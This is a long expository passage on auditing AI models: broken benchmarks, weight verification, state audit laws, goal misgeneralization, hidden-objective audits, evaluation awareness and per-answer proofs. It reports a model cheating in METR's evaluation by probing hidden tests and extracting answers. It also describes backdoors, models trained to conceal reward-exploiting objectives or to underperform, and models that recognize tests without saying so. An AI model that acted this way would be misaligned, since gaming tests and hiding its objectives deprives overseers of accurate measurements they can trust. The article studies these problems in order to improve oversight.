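OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Broken tasks can lower a score when overly strict tests reject good solutions, or raise it when tests check too little and accept incomplete ones. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. If a model passes 80.3% of the benchmark, broken tasks account for at least 7.7 points of its score by the agents' count and 14.4 by the engineers', even if it solved every sound task.

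OpenAI sells some of the models these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. Still, it published the counts from both reviews, and the second review overturned OpenAI's earlier advice.

### When a pass isn't a success

A network can score well on a test that works as written without doing the intended task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected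 a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

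The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although the model's behavior was the same. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. None of the methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

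METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was auditing.

The evaluation took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

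### The same network in the audit and in use

If the seller delivers the network as a file, anyone can confirm that it is the one the auditor tested. The auditor publishes a cryptographic *hash* of the tested file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The buyer computes the hash of the delivered file and checks that it matches, which takes seconds or minutes.

Many companies keep their weights secret and sell only access, so buyers can't tell whether the answers come from the audited network or a cheaper one. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can let them check. As in the zkLLMPoT protocol, the provider commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, then proves that those weights produced the results. The auditor publishes the score next to the commitment. Buyers can later pick some of the answers they have already received and ask for a proof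 that the same weights produced them.

These later proofs show that the network that earned the score also produced the answers, and buyers don't need one for every answer. If the provider secretly sends 1% of requests to another network, checking 300 random answers has about a 95% chance of exposing it. At the 131 seconds per sequence that zkLLMPoT estimates for a model with 13 billion parameters, 300 proofs would take about 11 hours on one graphics processor. That is practical for an occasional audit, but a provider couldn't prove every answer at that speed. The estimate is also only for evaluating a fixed text. Proving that a provider generated a long answer correctly, including any random choices, could take considerably more work.

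Even a perfect proof would cover only the weights, but a network in use also has instructions, tools and filters around it. METR had access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one it calls "railfree". It ran the model in its own agent software, although OpenAI had also sent a guide to setting up Codex. The same weights could score differently in each of these arrangements. A provider can also commit to its instructions and filters, but not to the websites and programs that an agent will encounter.

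### A returns model and a general-purpose model

The accuracy check is very useful to the shop because the shop's past orders resemble its future ones, the warehouse records the labels at no extra cost, and a mistake costs about the same on every order. The shop can test the delivered file on orders that arrived after the seller finished training, then repeat the test every month.

A general-purpose model has no single distribution to test. A score on SWE-bench Verified estimates accuracy on repairs to 12 Python projects, and nobody uses a model for exactly that. Couteau and colleagues suggest that if all uses of a model are publicly observable, an auditor could treat those uses as the distribution and sample from it. But providers generally keep conversations private, and users' requests change as models improve. Average accuracy over everyone's requests would also be a poor guide to accuracy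 on a particular hospital's requests.

A buyer can avoid much of this problem by asking a narrower question. If the shop wants a general-purpose model to answer customers' emails, its staff can judge the model's replies to 740 recent emails. This measures the share of bad replies to within five percentage points. The result applies only to the shop's emails, and only until the provider updates the model.

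This method can't practically detect rare, severe failures. If a model fails disastrously on one request in 100,000, a sample of 740 has less than a 1% chance of including such a failure. Seeing at least one with 95% probability would take about 300,000 requests, all of them resembling real use, which is hard to arrange when the danger comes from a few determined people. An auditor has to search for these failures instead of sampling at random. A search can prove that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't bound the failure rate as a random sample would. The auditor also has to consider that some models recognize when they are being tested.

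### What audit rules require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The audits are annual and start in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

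The engrossed (intermediate) version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must determine whether the company has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The audit clause does not require the auditor to test a model. The company must publish summaries of its own catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators took part, so an auditor could confirm that the company followed its testing procedure without repeating any of the tests.

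The bill has some bearing on scores. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover an invented test result, and it requires the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". It also protects the auditor's independence better than METR's arrangement did, since neither side may have a financial interest in the other and payment can't depend on the findings. The company must publish the auditor's report, but it may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material.

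California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires AI companies to hire one. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", which a state agency will designate based on their expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems, and it doesn't require developers to undergo one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and metrics they propose to use, so the state will at least collect methods for measuring models. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

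The companion law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell covered audits. They may not audit a company if they have an interest in it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not negotiate for a job there during the audit.

More rules may follow. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would license verification organizations and require large developers to hire them for audits, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

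The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an independent measurement. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. These evaluations concern systemic risks, so they don't have to confirm the accuracy a provider advertises. Whether two models are similarly safe also depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, so a contaminated or broken benchmark could help a provider avoid the evaluation that might have exposed the problem.

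## What confirmed accuracy says about a network's objectives

An accuracy check and a near-optimality check both concern how often a network gives the wrong answer on one distribution. An auditor of a network that answers emails, writes code or operates software may also want to know what it is trying to achieve, because that affects its behavior in situations the test left out. The question makes sense even if networks have no desires. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the goal that designers reward in training the *intended objective*, and the goal that the trained system appears to pursue its *behavioral objective*. An auditor cannot use either check to distinguish two behavioral objectives that almost always lead to the same action on the tested distribution.

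### Objectives that share a score

Suppose the objective of the shop's email network might be either to give customers correct answers or to give answers that the shop's staff will mark as correct. Both objectives lead to the same reply unless the staff would miss a mistake. If the replies differ on a fraction p of emails, the network's true loss under one objective is within p of its true loss under the other, because the rest of the replies are identical.

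Because the accuracy check uses the staff's marks as labels, it can even favor the wrong objective. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Even perfect training labels wouldn't determine which objective a network learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a system trained on such labels may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and that both policies are optimal on the training distribution.

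If a random email produces a disagreement with probability p, an auditor who draws n emails misses every disagreement with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3, so the auditor needs about 3/p emails to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. For p = 10⁻⁶, that is three million emails, and judging the replies at five minutes each would take staff 250,000 hours. If the network handles 100 million emails, about a hundred disagreements would occur.

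A near-optimality check leaves the same gap. If a network differs from the best one in its class on at most a fraction ε of inputs, its loss is at most L(H) + ε, so it passes. With ε = 0.05, it can do anything on one input in twenty and still pass. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ would close most of the gap, but the earlier lower bound for the 8-bit network with 25 million weights and noisy labels would then rise to about 280 trillion labelled examples. No sample size helps if the objectives differ only on inputs that never occur in the test distribution.

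A trainer can also hide such differences on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can give any classifier hidden behavior that no efficient test can find by running the classifier. They also proved that, for two particular training methods, no efficient test can find the hidden behavior even with the weights and the training data, if the Continuous Learning With Errors and Sparse PCA problems are hard.

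Most of the experimental evidence is about objectives that arose by accident, or that researchers planted so that others could look for them.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An auditor would have confirmed an excellent score no matter how many levels they drew from the training distribution.

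The agent's failure doesn't fully reveal its goal. "Move right" and "move toward the wall at the end" both explain the behavior, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favor "move right". In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not indicated whether the goal was the color or the shape.

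Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to collect coins elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a small fraction of training levels where the wrong goal lowers the score may not be enough to rule that goal out. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and pursuing the wrong goal lowers the agent's score on only a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is within α of the best possible, and it is near-optimal for any tolerance of at least α. But if the wrong goal lowers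 the score by more than 0.8 on every level the agent meets in use, its average score there will be more than 0.8 below the best.

They then tested whether ordinary training produces such agents, using three small maze games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. With the usual training method, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest games until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. These results come from small networks in artificial mazes, so the thresholds are weak evidence about language models, but they show that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal even when some of the training data contradict that goal.

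Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, a shortfall called *regret*. They prove that an agent that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret can't have this problem. In the corner game, their regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the levels separated the goals. The most advanced method worked in all three games at every nonzero proportion they tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but it computed the best score from an exact solution of each maze. When it instead estimated that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game.

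An auditor could search for high-regret situations too, but measuring regret requires knowing the best achievable score, which is a problem for near-optimality checks in general. The method also assumes that somebody can generate situations that separate the goals and can reward the right behavior in them.

### Searching for a planted objective

Instead of measuring accuracy, an auditor can look for a hidden objective directly. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams that didn't know the objective found it. They also cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and co-authors in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

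Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often such searches succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They planted one behavior in each of 56 copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviors included flattering the user and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the copies not to confess.

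The investigator, which ran on the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a copy and then listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which has another model write many varied texts for the copy to continue, raised this to 58.0%. For the hardest copies, which had learned their behavior from example conversations and were then trained more strictly not to confess, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

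The positive-feedback behavior is a small-scale version of the rare-input problem, because it appears only when the user seems to be from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found the behavior by chatting. With a tool that makes the target write the user's messages, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one copy and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users claimed to be from Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the copy treated people from different companies.

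Success rates in real audits may be higher or lower than these. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually, but a stronger investigator might find more. Their investigator also knew that every copy had something to find and always listed ten guesses, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would falsely flag a harmless network.

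### Networks that recognize tests

An audit sample only helps if the network behaves on it as it does in ordinary use, and language models can often distinguish the two. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7, when shown transcripts of tests of its alignment, often recognized them as tests and identified their exact purpose.

Models seem to be getting better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which the models mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0%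 for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An auditor who searched only the models' written reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that the models were becoming less aware of tests.

Suppose a network misbehaves on 10% of the tasks it doesn't recognize as tests and never on those it does. The auditor measures a misbehavior rate of about 8.8% if the network recognizes 12.5% of tests, about 5.5% if it recognizes 45.5%, and zero if it recognizes all of them. In all three cases, the rate in ordinary use is 10%, assuming the network never mistakes ordinary use for a test.

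An auditor can correct for an ordinary change in the mix of inputs by reweighting categories, but here the difference between test and use itself triggers the change in behavior. The auditor could correct the figure if it knew which tests the network had recognized, but Donnelly and colleagues' main experiment suggests that this is hard to find out. They trained a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a § sign in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning the test in words. With no hint in its instructions, it added the sign to 91% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and to 8% of answers in a collection of real user conversations. It never added the sign on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, unless its instructions hinted at the behavior.

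They used the sign as an answer key to test three families of tools that read a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. None consistently beat chance at predicting whether the sign would appear, even though this model relied on conspicuous cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier on the activations of each of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. The two results are compatible because that task is easier than telling whether a network recognized one particular prompt as a test.

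It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and other work in which it had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. An auditor therefore has to rule out the 10% example above, but it is not an estimate of what current models do.

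The problem disappears when the test inputs are ordinary inputs. A network that predicts product returns receives the same kind of record whether the shop is testing it or using it. An auditor of a general-purpose model could also replay real requests. But real requests rarely give the model a chance to do something disastrous, so auditors invent scenarios that do, and invented scenarios are easier to recognize as tests.

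### What high accuracy rules out

A confirmed accuracy still rules out many objectives. The 299 correct answers in a row that show a loss below 1% also show, with the same confidence, that the network isn't following any objective that would make it answer wrongly more often than that, such as recommending the most expensive product to everyone. A wider test distribution rules out more objectives. For example, a few dozen CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins would have exposed the agent that ran to the right.

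An auditor needs 3/p samples when they don't know where to look. If they can name a rival objective, they can construct cases in which it would lead to a different action, and a handful of these may be enough even if p is one in a million. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses this idea on models that might be seeking reward instead of doing what their developer intends. The two objectives typically produce the same behavior, but they lead to different actions when the model believes that the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want. The result holds only for the kind of task tested, since a model might follow one objective in ordinary chat and the other on tasks that resemble its training.

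Targeted testing can only rule out rivals that somebody has thought of, and the network may recognize the constructed cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to extrapolate for behaviors that the auditor can describe but can't trigger at will. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the behavior, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so 100,000 test queries might support a forecast for 100 million uses. This takes far fewer queries than random sampling, but it relies on the trend continuing and on test queries that resemble real ones.

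Brute-force sampling is also possible for simple behaviors. *PosteriorBench* (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small language model and searched them automatically for seven behaviors, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. No such search pattern exists for detecting that a network is pursuing a different objective.

### When single errors are cheap

An auditor may not need to know a network's objective if no single decision matters much. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes this argument in *low stakes alignment*. If serious harm would take many bad decisions, the developer can keep training the system on the decisions that actually arise. When the system starts to behave badly, it does only a little harm before the behavior appears in the new data and further training changes it. Average performance is then the right thing to measure,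 and nobody has to foresee every unusual situation.

The shop's returns model fits this description. If the auditor has confirmed a loss of at most 21% and each mistake costs at most $5, then the expected cost of mistakes on 10,000 orders a month is at most $10,500, whatever the reason for them. This holds while new orders resemble the tested ones, and the monthly test would show when they no longer do.

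The argument fails when a single decision can do great damage. If a network answers 100 million emails and wrongly refunds $30 in one case per million, the shop loses about $3,000. If the network can also make payments from the shop's bank account, one transfer could bankrupt the shop before anyone retrains it. Christiano's condition is hard for capable systems to meet, because they must be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. His argument identifies an easier part of the alignment problem but doesn't show that real systems meet the condition.

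The stakes depend partly on what the network is allowed to do, which the buyer can restrict. A daily limit on refunds or a delay before large payments brings an email network closer to the case in which its accuracy is enough. Such limits are much harder to design for an agent that writes and runs its own code.

### What inspecting the weights adds

Unlike the shop's customers, an auditor may have the weights and could look for signs of an objective that never showed up in the sample. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator several tools for this. On the easiest group of copies, the five tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On copies with the stricter training against confession, they lowered it by about four percentage points, apparently in part because noisy results led the investigator to follow false leads.

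Inspection made a large difference for one copy, which had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognizable topics. But the best tools that only prompt the model found it in 15 of 16. Inspection therefore adds some evidence, though so far less than better prompting has.

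Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a network has a hidden objective, and searches for one with a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 58% of hidden objectives and finds none in this network, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If it detects only 22%, the chance falls to about 8%. Both reductions are useful, but they leave much more doubt about the network's objectives than an accuracy check leaves about its accuracy. Under its assumptions, the 2022 theorem also means that no efficient inspection can reliably detect deliberately hidden behavior for every training method. It doesn't rule out inspection that works on objectives nobody tried to hide.

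### Checking each answer

If a network proves each of its correct answers, the buyer doesn't have to rely on its average accuracy. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with a student who gets an answer from a language model that scores 90% on algebra tests, which doesn't guarantee that this particular answer is correct. The paper proposes training models to prove each answer to a verifier, which is a simple, hand-written program. The verifier's soundness applies to each input separately, whatever model produced the answer.

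As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a network to compute greatest common divisors and prove its results. One way to prove such a result is to write it as a combination of the two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, which equals 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier only has to check that 6 divides both numbers and that the arithmetic is right.

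This avoids the rare-input problem. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most one in a trillion, then the chance that it accepts even one over 100 million uses is at most one in 10,000, whatever the network's objective. The buyer also needs no labels to measure how often answers pass. If 95% pass and the verifier accepts wrong answers at most 1% of the time, at least 94% of the answers are correct.

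Per-answer proofs don't reveal the network's objective, but they make the objective matter much less. A network with a bad objective can still refuse to answer, fail to provide a proof when it would be most useful, or choose whichever correct answer best serves that objective. For example, if the task is to write a program that sorts a list, a proof that the output is sorted doesn't rule out that the program also sends the list to somebody else, unless the definition of a correct program forbids that.

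Interactive proofs exist for a wide range of mathematically defined problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. In practice, the obstacle is usually that the problem has no suitable mathematical definition. For example, no formula determines whether a reply to a customer is correct, and nobody can prove today that a customer will return an order next week.

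A person could act as the verifier where no program can. The classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies people who may make mistakes when they question a model about an answer. Suppose a member of the shop's staff misses a flaw in a reply 20% of the time. Over five independent rounds of questions, the flaw would survive with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If an explanation that fools the person once fools them every time, the probability stays at 20% however many rounds there are.
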